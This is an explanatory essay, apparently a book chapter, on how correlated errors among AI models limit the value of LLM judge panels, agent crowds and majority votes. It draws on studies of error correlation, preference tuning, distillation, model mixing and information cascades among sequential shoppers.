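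All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item on average. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, the 290 they all got right and 29 of the 51 they all got wrong. A unanimous verdict was therefore wrong about one time in eleven (9.1%), compared with about one time in 5,000 if errors were independent. On the other 22 items they all got wrong, the judges split between the two wrong answers, so a reader would have seen a disagreement in which neither side was correct.

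Kohli's breakdown by how the votes fell allows a check on the blind-spot model:

| Vote | Items | Majority right | Predicted under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Unanimity was the best sign of a correct answer, probably because shared successes outnumbered shared failures by nearly six to one. That ratio puts this panel much closer to the last column of the earlier table than to the middle one. The paradox about unanimity may therefore apply to questions on which agents ought to disagree, but it is not a general rule for reading AI panels. The shortfall on eight-to-one votes is in some ways more worrying, because a reader who trusted the independence calculation would be almost certain of a verdict that was wrong more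 than a fifth of the time.

The result held up when Kohli changed the task and the instructions. The panel was worth 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes on two similar datasets, and 1.99 on a test in which judges chose the better of two answers. The best single judge beat the panel on all three, by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the output changed almost nothing. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, leaving 1.94 effective votes. Judges from different families were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same family. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independence, with one exception. That method was unstable, doing better on some datasets but making the panel worse on another.

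Some of the panel's errors were really minority opinions, so it may not have done as badly as it seems. About 70% of the 51 items that every judge got wrong were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Human disagreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes.

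The other is the comparison with people. Kohli reports 5.79 effective votes for human labellers on the main task, and 4.78 and 4.03 on the two similar datasets. These figures come from drawing ten labels for each item at random from the pool of 100, as though the labellers were interchangeable, rather than from panels of nine identifiable people. Drawing labels this way hides any one person's habit of making the same kind of mistake on many items. The labels also come from the same crowd that defined the correct answer. The human advantage may well be real, but I wouldn't rely on its exact size.

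Human experts' judgments can also be highly correlated. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled how shared information and training make judges alike. They cite average correlations of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.391 because they are correlations between the experts' estimates, while the formula requires the correlation between their errors.

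### Thirty-two judges, and twenty-one

If the ceiling is real, a much larger panel should provide no more effective votes than Kohli's. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three datasets and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes.

Li and colleagues also showed that how much a panel is worth depends on what it is for. Scoring each vote as right or wrong ignores which wrong answer a judge chose. So they also tested the panel as a substitute for an opinion poll, measuring how well its votes reproduced the full distribution of human opinion, for instance that 60% of people chose one label, 30% another and 10% a third. By this measure, the 32 models did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels per item. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

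A third measure, the number of different directions in which the models deviated from human opinion, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The effective number for the same answers was therefore about 2, 2 to 4, or 4 to 6, depending on the target, so a claim that a crowd is worth two opinions is incomplete unless it states the target. In a separate test of whether online comments were toxic, with a partly different panel of 32, the three measures gave 1.68, 1.49 and 2.84.

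Amazon's researchers got a better result in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), where models checked 12,726 product listings to decide whether the text supported a stated attribute, such as colour or frame material, contradicted it or left it open. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges. Their mean error correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges that shared a model and 0.34 between judges that didn't, so changing the model lowered it more than rewording the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

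These judges were about as correlated as Kohli's, but the panel was much more useful. Its majority was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. The average judge was right 88% of the time, so voting removed more than half of the errors, compared with about a seventh in Kohli's main test. The two panels had nearly equal effective numbers but gained very different amounts from voting, as the example of the two crowds suggested they could.

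Part of Amazon's gain may come from how the researchers set the right answers. Each listing started with a label from the program that generated it, and the researchers accepted that label without human review when the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 89% of the listings, so the majority counted as right on those by definition. An expert audited 400 of them and overturned 12, none of which were among the 100 unanimous verdicts in the audit. Correcting for errors at that rate would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93% and might raise the best judge's.

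### Diversity and accuracy

Since the trouble is that agents err alike, it seems natural to conclude that a more diverse crowd is a more accurate one. People often support this with the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised. Let θ be the true value, x̄ the average estimate, and xᵢ each person's estimate. Then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

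In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from the crowd's average, x̄. This follows from writing each person's error as the difference between their estimate and x̄ plus the difference between x̄ and θ, then squaring and averaging. The cross terms vanish because differences from an average add up to zero.

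Suppose three people guess 1,150, 1,230 and 1,280 lb for an ox that weighs 1,200 lb. Their average guess is 1,220 lb, so the crowd's squared error is 400. This equals the average individual squared error (about 3,267) minus the diversity (about 2,867), as it does for any set of guesses.

Lowering the first guess by 100 lb and raising the last by 100 lb increases the crowd's diversity to 18,200. But the average guess is still 1,220 lb, so the crowd is exactly as wrong as before. The average individual error has also risen, to 18,600, which offsets the added diversity. The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numbers. It implies that more diversity lowers the crowd's error if individual error stays the same. It doesn't settle whether a particular way of adding diversity will leave individual error the same, which anyone assembling a crowd needs to know.

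Douven therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, and distinguishes it from mere spread among the estimates. The effective-number formula shows that, with individual accuracy fixed, a lower ρ means more spread within the crowd and a smaller error in its average. Spread from other sources doesn't reduce that error. For example, instructing some agents to rate every kettle a star too high and others a star too low would make the ratings more varied without adding information.

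Still, there is evidence that choosing less redundant members can help. Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that experts who lower a group's average correlation can improve its judgment more than experts with the best individual records. Li and colleagues found something similar when they compared every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 models. Replacing one or two of the most accurate members with models that ranked 15th to 32nd made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy, though only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

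### A bounded value

Consensus among similar agents is still evidence, at least in the panels measured so far. Kohli's judges were right on 91% of the items they agreed on and 63% of those they didn't. In the blind-spot model with b = 0.05, a reader who starts at even odds and learns that a large majority said yes should become 95% confident that yes is correct.

A likelihood ratio of 19 is enough to settle an open question, but not to make an improbable claim likely. Someone who gave a claim a 1% chance should raise that to 16%, whereas nine independent witnesses would justify 95%. However large the crowd, its majority verdict can reach a ratio of 1,000 only if blind spots affect fewer than one question in a thousand.

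Extra agents help at first by averaging out their individual errors. After that, they only show more precisely what the model's verdict is. A shopper who has read 20 reviews from one model's agents probably already knows its verdict, and the remaining 880 don't change the chance that the model is wrong about this kettle.

Measuring how often that happens requires many questions with known answers. Amazon's record of no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, so on its own it can't establish odds better than about 32 to 1 that the next unanimous verdict is right.

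## How alike AI models' errors are, and why

Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, but nine models are a small sample. Other researchers have compared hundreds of models on thousands of questions with known answers. Their figures differ widely, partly because they count shared errors differently.

### Counting shared errors

How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of how alike their errors are, because it mostly reflects how accurate the models are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions and grouped the models by how often they picked the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic makes both Claude models. The researchers took this as a sign that shared ability makes models alike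 more than shared origin does. But Opus was right 87% of the time, Gemini 91% and Sonnet 80%, so even if their errors were unrelated, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of the questions, and Opus and Sonnet on only 70%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by taking only the questions that both models get wrong and measuring how often the two choose the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked among those at random would match a third of the time.

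This measure is also incomplete, because it ignores how often both models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions, independently, and always choose the same wrong option when both err. They score 100%, yet they give the same wrong answer on only 1% of questions. Two other models err on the same 10% of questions as each other and choose the same wrong option half the time. They score only 50%, but they give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions.

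*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) closes this gap by starting from all the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong. The first pair above gives the same wrong answer on about 5% of those questions, and the second pair on 50%. The paper then corrects for chance, using the two models' error rates and how often other models choose each question's wrong answers.

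A fourth measure comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues calculate observed agreement as the chance that two answers match when one is drawn from each model's probabilities for the options. The score therefore depends on how confident the models are, as well as on which options they favour. For example, two models might favour the same option on every ten-option question and be right half the time. They score 0.04 if each gives its favourite a probability of 30%, and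 0.75 if each gives it 90%.

All these measures except plain agreement need an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to detect some shared errors without one. They ask two models separately about contradictory claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because at least one of the claims must be false. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions were enough to prove that at least 11% were. The method misses errors by models that accept the false claim and reject the true one.

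### What the measurements found

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
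| Pairs of models above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

Part of the gap between the two leaderboards' 42% and 60% arises because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which makes an accidental match less likely. As a share of the possible agreement beyond chance, the results are closer, at 34% and 40%.

Models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict partly because of how the questions are written. People who write exams try to make the wrong options tempting, and one is often more tempting than the others, so two students from different countries might both choose it. The excess over chance therefore shows that models' errors aren't independent, but not that anything about AI makes them alike.

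In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences for each pair of models. The typical correlation was about 0.65. That figure is harder to interpret because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. If the human rated a résumé carelessly, both models seem to make the same mistake.

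Shared errors weakened the majority vote in the Colombian results. When models got one of the 305 four-option multiple-choice questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter even when the voters' errors are independent, so losing to the best model doesn't prove that the models share errors. The average model in this test was right about 75% of the time. Fifteen independent voters that accurate would reach a correct majority on about 98% of questions, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by roughly 14 points. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models.

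Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tried cleverer ways of pooling. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five models, with sizes from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and combined them by five rules:

- The answer with the most votes wins.
- The single most confident answer wins.
- Votes count in proportion to stated confidence.
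- Votes count in proportion to how popular the model expects its answer to be.
- The answer that is more popular than the models predicted wins.

The last rule can lead a group to the right answer when a minority knows the truth and expects to be outvoted. None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer from one model across the four sets of yes-or-no questions. The models' stated confidence was about as closely related to how much they agreed with each other as to whether they were right.

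One of the four sets, a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, deserves less weight because the exam's makers had screened out questions that leading models could already answer, which makes shared failures likely. Accuracy on that set was 5.7%, far below what coin flips would achieve. Reversing the rule about surprisingly popular answers made it right 80% of the time there, but the reversed rule did no better than chance elsewhere.

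Models also converge on wrong answers when they have no multiple-choice options to pick from. In a separate test on mathematics problems with free-form answers, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed a problem, they reached the same wrong answer 53% of the time. This may be partly because mathematical errors are often easy ones to make, such as forgetting a minus sign.

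### Better models, more similar mistakes

On both leaderboards, more accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. This held after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two large collections of questions. Harder questions didn't cause the rise, since the similarity score was nearly the same at every level of difficulty. Because the score takes confidence into account, growing confidence might explain some of the rise, but the trend also appeared with measures that ignore confidence.

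*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which compares models that judge which of two answers is better, supports the earlier evidence on one benchmark but not on a second. On the first benchmark, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among several of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between a leading model and a weaker one with publicly available weights was only 0.07. On the second benchmark, where the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the weaker group.

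Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this trend. If the key is wrong, good models that all give the correct answer seem to share an error. Suppose 3% of the key is wrong. A model that scores 70% has 30% of its answers marked wrong, and the key accounts for only a tenth of those. For a model that scores 94%, the key could account for half of the apparent errors, and another good model would share nearly all of that half.

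Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, looked for errors in the answer key of a set of numerical questions. Of the 529 questions, they flagged 29 on which the models agreed closely with one another but differed widely from the key. Four of the 29 had an answer that could be verified independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing every flagged question lowered the models' average error by only about 5%. But the models were small and often missed by a factor of a hundred, so a few wrong labels had little effect on the average. The same audit of a strong model on an easier test might give a very different result.

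A rising correlation doesn't mean that models are wrong together more often. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both err on a question is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that each err 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong on about 15% of questions. If their error rates fall to 10% while the correlation rises to 0.5, they are both wrong on only 5.5%. But a second opinion becomes slightly less useful, because when the first model errs, the second now errs 55% of the time, up from 51%.

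It is unclear whether the trend continues in the newest models, because newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in the Colombian test (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4).

### Common text and common ancestors

The most familiar explanation for shared errors is that developers train their models on much of the same text. A misconception repeated on thousands of web pages will reach every model trained on those pages. The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small models from different developers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The correlation between errors was 0.40 for different models and 0.68 for repeated runs of the same model. Shared training text is a likely source of the correlation between different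 models, but their later training was also similar.

Models can agree even when there is no correct answer, so shared misconceptions can't be the whole explanation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed several models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each one. Some pairs of models scored up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score corrects for any letter that both models favour overall, so those models must have responded similarly to details of the strings, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them.

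Habits like these can look like missing knowledge on a real test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest such pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options around, the errors followed the letter rather than the question. Most of the pattern came from one very small model, so the finding doesn't justify dismissing the leaderboard results, though it does support shuffling the options.

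Some models are alike because a developer can take an existing base model, train it further and release the result under a new name. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two from the same company did so about 7 points more often. On HELM, a Llama model that handles images gave the same wrong answer as the text-only model it was built from on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

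The closest match Kim and colleagues mention was between models from two different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, but it seems very unlikely that they were developed independently. A reader who saw only the two names would have counted them as separate opinions.

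A model's architecture may affect its errors less than its training data does. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer design common to most language models, with a Falcon3 transformer from the same developer. The Mamba model's errors were more like those of its transformer sibling than those of similarly accurate transformers from other companies. However, the comparison covered only a handful of small models.

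### Training on other models' answers

Developers often train one model on answers or labels that another model produced, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. The new model can then learn the old one's mistakes.

An experiment by Goel and colleagues on how a weak model can teach a stronger one also shows how much the student picks up the teacher's errors. Using 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, they trained a small teacher model on correct labels, had it label more examples, and trained a larger student model on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels. The student was wrong on about 3% of the test questions that both the teacher and the comparison model got right, but on 28% of those that the teacher got wrong and the comparison model got right.

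Some of that difference must come from the second group of questions being harder. But the comparison model showed that the student had the capacity to answer those questions, and the student still often repeated its teacher's mistake. It also repeated some of its teacher's correct answers. The student was right on 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and the comparison model got wrong, compared with about 12% of those that both got wrong. If several developers train on the output of one popular model, their models can inherit some of the same errors even though none of the developers copied its weights.

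### Preference tuning

After a model has learned to imitate text, developers usually tune it to favour the answers that human or automated raters prefer. A common method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. It trains the model to make the answer raters preferred more probable relative to the other, while penalizing large departures from the model's behaviour before tuning.

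To see whether this makes errors more alike, Begin and colleagues compared models from just before and just after the tuning. The Allen Institute for AI publishes each stage of its Tülu 3 models, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A Princeton group has released a similar pair of 8-billion-parameter models, in which the second was tuned directly from the first. Begin and colleagues ran each model repeatedly on sets of 50 TruthfulQA questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculated the error correlation between runs. The last column below applies the formula for the effective number of opinions to ten such runs.

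| Model | Preference tuning | Error correlation | Accuracy | Ten runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | Before | 0.56 | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| | After | 0.80 | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | Before | 0.47 | 67.9% | 1.9 |
| | After | 0.75 | 78.1% | 1.3 |
| Princeton, 8 billion | Before | 0.18 | 54.3% | 3.8 |
| | After | 0.64 | 58.8% | 1.5 |

The correlation rose in all three comparisons. The Princeton increase is the largest but the least informative, because a model that is right 54% of the time on two-option questions is close to guessing, and guesses don't correlate. Training the smaller Tülu model further, by rewarding answers that a program could check, raised the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.83, within the margin of error.

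In the main test, ten agents on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct traded on the answers in a simulated market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With 5 to 40 agents, the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

These are strong results about repeated runs of one model, but a higher correlation between runs doesn't necessarily make the majority's answer worse. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to some question 60% of the time before tuning and 95% of the time afterwards. Ten runs that used to split six to four are now nearly unanimous, and the correlation has risen, but the majority was wrong both times. Tuning has removed the visible disagreement that might have warned a reader. Anyone who uses only one agent is better off with the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, which was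 right ten percentage points more often.

Goel and colleagues have some evidence that tuning makes different models resemble one another, which the experiment also doesn't show. When the models compared were versions tuned to follow instructions rather than untuned ones, the Falcon3 transformer's similarity score was 0.17 instead of 0.04 with a Llama model, and 0.16 instead of 0.02 with a Mistral model. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar data for this tuning. But tuned models also give their top answers higher probability, which would raise the score even if those answers had stayed the same, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

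### Reading the same pages

Assistants that search the web can also share an error because they read the same source. If three of them look up a kettle's capacity and find the same page with the wrong figure, all three may repeat it, even if they come from different companies and learned from entirely different text. The correlations above come from models that answered without searching, so they may understate how often assistants with web access err together.

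Searching the web can also remove shared errors. Some of the Colombian questions that almost every model failed required knowing a regulation that wasn't in the prompt, or a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling too recent for the models' training data. A model that could look up the ruling might have answered correctly. Web access therefore replaces some errors from shared ignorance with errors from shared sources. Which kind is more common depends on the question. Models that search are much more likely to share an error about a niche product with only one detailed page about it than about a court ruling with an official text.

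### Why varied answers can hide the same error

An operator who runs 900 agents on one model can easily make their reviews look different by giving them personas, such as a grumpy retiree or a student, and varying their prompts slightly. This makes their errors more independent only if it changes how the agents reach a verdict.

Sampling temperature is the simplest case. A model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. The temperature setting T changes how often it draws unlikely words by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose a model has to answer in one word, and at a temperature of 1 it gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right answer 10%. At 1.5, the wrong answer still has 81%. A higher temperature brings the two probabilities closer together but never makes the right answer the more likely one, so most agents in a large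 enough group will still choose the wrong answer. When agents write out their reasoning first, an unusual early word can lead to a different conclusion, so the effect of temperature is less certain.

In practice, raising the temperature seems to have little effect on a group's combined answer. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for teams of ten agents making numerical estimates, the spread of the estimates more than quadrupled, but the error of the team's average changed by about 1% at most.

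Begin and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the error correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy. This made ten agents equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, up from 1.2. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also dropped from about 70% to 62%, so adding random mistakes is a poor way to make agents independent.

Personas worked better in the same study. Ten agents with different roles, such as a sceptic, a Bayesian and a domain expert, had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.60 for ten identical agents, and were worth 2.1 independent opinions instead of 1.6. Their accuracy was 73%, against 70% for the identical agents, a difference well within the margin of error. The roles may have had more effect than a change of voice would because they tell an agent how to think about a question.

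Fortuna and Bertalanič tried something similar by giving each agent its own estimation method. For example, one had to start from a known quantity of the same kind, and another had to set upper and lower limits. The agent team's error fell by 4.6%, and so did the part of the error that repeated runs share. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of methods they had tried, so the result is only promising.

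Tieman and Markou's findings also suggest that differences in what models say are a poor guide to differences in their errors. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then tested the same models on ten benchmarks. To compare the structure of two models' replies, they measured how much better the replies compressed together than separately, after adjusting for length and the characters used. The more the replies differed in structure, the fewer wrong answers the models shared. This held on all ten benchmarks, but the link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. After accounting for these structural differences, they found that differences in the replies' meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors.

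### When mixing models helps

If agents on one model share most of their errors, using different models should help, and several experiments show that it does. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to estimate people's weights, the mass of small objects and the prices of products from photographs, with 100 items of each kind. The median of the three models' estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so their errors partly cancelled. No single model was best on every task, and varying the temperature added no significant benefit.

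The middle of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth, which favors the median in a ranking like this. The datasets were also small. Still, someone who doesn't know in advance which model will do best on a task is safer using the median than picking a model at random.

Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a much larger test on questions whose answers people can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. About 91% of the variation in a typical model's error came from its average error on each question, which repeated runs share. Combining thirty runs of one model therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the runs had erred in random directions on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

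Once the researchers held the question fixed, the remaining errors of different runs were essentially unrelated, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's account of hard problems. Different models often erred in the same direction. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at a few million. After the researchers removed this tendency, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

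A team of five different models with similar accuracy still had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each repeated one of those models. But none of 4,928 possible mixtures of the 15 models significantly beat a team made up only of the most accurate one. The models in this study were small and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the leading models might behave differently.

The choice of models also affects how often a group is wrong. When Tieman and Markou chose five models whose replies had little structure in common, majority vote produced about 10% fewer wrong answers than it did with random groups of similar ability. Choosing models by company is a cruder method. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, and compared pairs within and across model families. Pairing across families lowered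 the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared false claims rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so finding two accurate models helped far more than finding two unrelated ones.

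The studies that favour mixing models and those that don't mostly make different comparisons. A mixed crowd tends to beat its typical member, as the Colombian vote did, but often loses to its best one, though Amazon's panel for checking product listings was an exception. The comparison with the typical member is usually the relevant one for a reader of reviews, who can't find out which agent runs on the best model.

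### People err together too

People share errors too, so human crowds might not do better on the same questions. The experts in Broomell and Budescu's examples gave highly correlated judgments, and TruthfulQA's questions are based on false beliefs that many people hold. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research going back to 1910 showing that human estimates of size also drift towards the middle of the range. Talebirad and colleagues cite a study of human crowds in which the median beat 65% of individual guesses, close to the 68% they found for models.

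Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Creative tasks have no wrong answers, so this is weak evidence about errors. To compare people with models properly, researchers would need to give a panel of identifiable people the same questions as the models and count their shared errors in the same way.

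Such a comparison could well show that the errors of two models from different companies are no more alike than those of two people who went to the same school. It would be less likely to show the same for 900 agents running on one model. In Begin and colleagues' tests, repeated runs of one model had error correlations of 0.59 to 0.83, depending on the model. At 0.59, even an unlimited number of runs provides only as much evidence as 1.7 independent opinions.

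## When agents follow one another

The error correlations in the studies so far come mostly from models that answered separately. On a review site or a social network, agents can also see what earlier agents chose. If they follow one another, the crowd can end up barely more reliable than one of its members, even when each member has good evidence of its own.

### How a cascade starts

An information cascade occurs when people or agents follow earlier choices and stop revealing what they themselves know. The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model, published the same year. In both models, everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

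In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as whether to buy a certain kettle.

1. The kettle is as likely to be good as bad.
2. Each shopper has a private signal, perhaps a friend's opinion, that is right with probability p. The signals' errors are independent.
3. Each shopper sees whether earlier shoppers bought the kettle, but not what their signals were.
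4. Each shopper makes whichever choice is more likely to be right, and flips a coin if it's a tie.

Let p be 0.7. The first shopper has only her own signal, so her choice reveals it. Suppose she buys. If the second shopper's signal is also good, he buys too. If his signal is bad, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin.

Suppose both of them bought, and the third shopper's own signal is bad. The first purchase has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin flip. Its probability was 85% if the kettle is good and 65% if it is bad, a ratio of about 1.3. Together the two purchases favour the kettle by 3.05 to 1. Her bad signal, at 3 to 7, lowers that to 1.3 to 1, which still favours the kettle, so she buys. The fourth shopper knows she would have bought whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He faces the same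 odds she did and also buys whatever his signal is, as does everyone after him.

Two refusals start a cascade in the other direction. A purchase and a refusal cancel out, and the third shopper starts afresh. If the kettle is good, the first two shoppers start a correct cascade with probability p(p + 1)/2, or 59.5%, and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the next two shoppers face the same chances. The probability that the crowd ends up in a correct cascade is therefore 59.5% divided by 79%, or in general

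$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For p = 0.7, an endless queue of shoppers who look at one another's choices settles on the right one about 75% of the time. That is better than one shopper alone, who is right 70% of the time, but worse than the majority of three shoppers who choose independently, which is right 78% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten shoppers go by without starting one is about one in 2,400.

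For an onlooker who knows how the purchases came about, 900 in a row favour the kettle by 3.05 to 1, exactly as much as the first two did. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) call this a "complete blockage of learning" in a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. The coin flips make the crowd somewhat less accurate. If torn shoppers followed their own signal instead, the crowd would be right about 84% of the time, as often as a majority vote of five shoppers using only their own signals.

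*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and all start out thinking A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them then get a private signal favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so the second person follows the slight initial preference for A, and all hundred end up eating there.

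### What breaks a cascade

Cascades are fragile because little evidence supports them. Suppose a magazine that is right only 57% of the time gives the kettle a bad review after 900 people have bought it. The odds in the kettle's favour fall from 3.05 to 2.3, slightly less than a shopper's own signal is worth, so the next shopper with a bad signal will act on it and choices become informative again. A shopper whose private signal is right 80% of the time would also break the cascade, by ignoring the crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that people may abandon a cascade if they merely suspect that circumstances have changed, for instance that the manufacturer has switched factories.

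In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000), Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed that whether a crowd can be relied on to escape a wrong consensus depends on whether there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. If there is no limit, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to defy even a long run of identical choices, and the crowd will settle on the truth in the end. If there is a limit, the crowd can stay wrong forever. Agents that all skim the same kind of product page probably face such a limit, while a crowd that occasionally includes someone who has taken the product apart is closer to having none.

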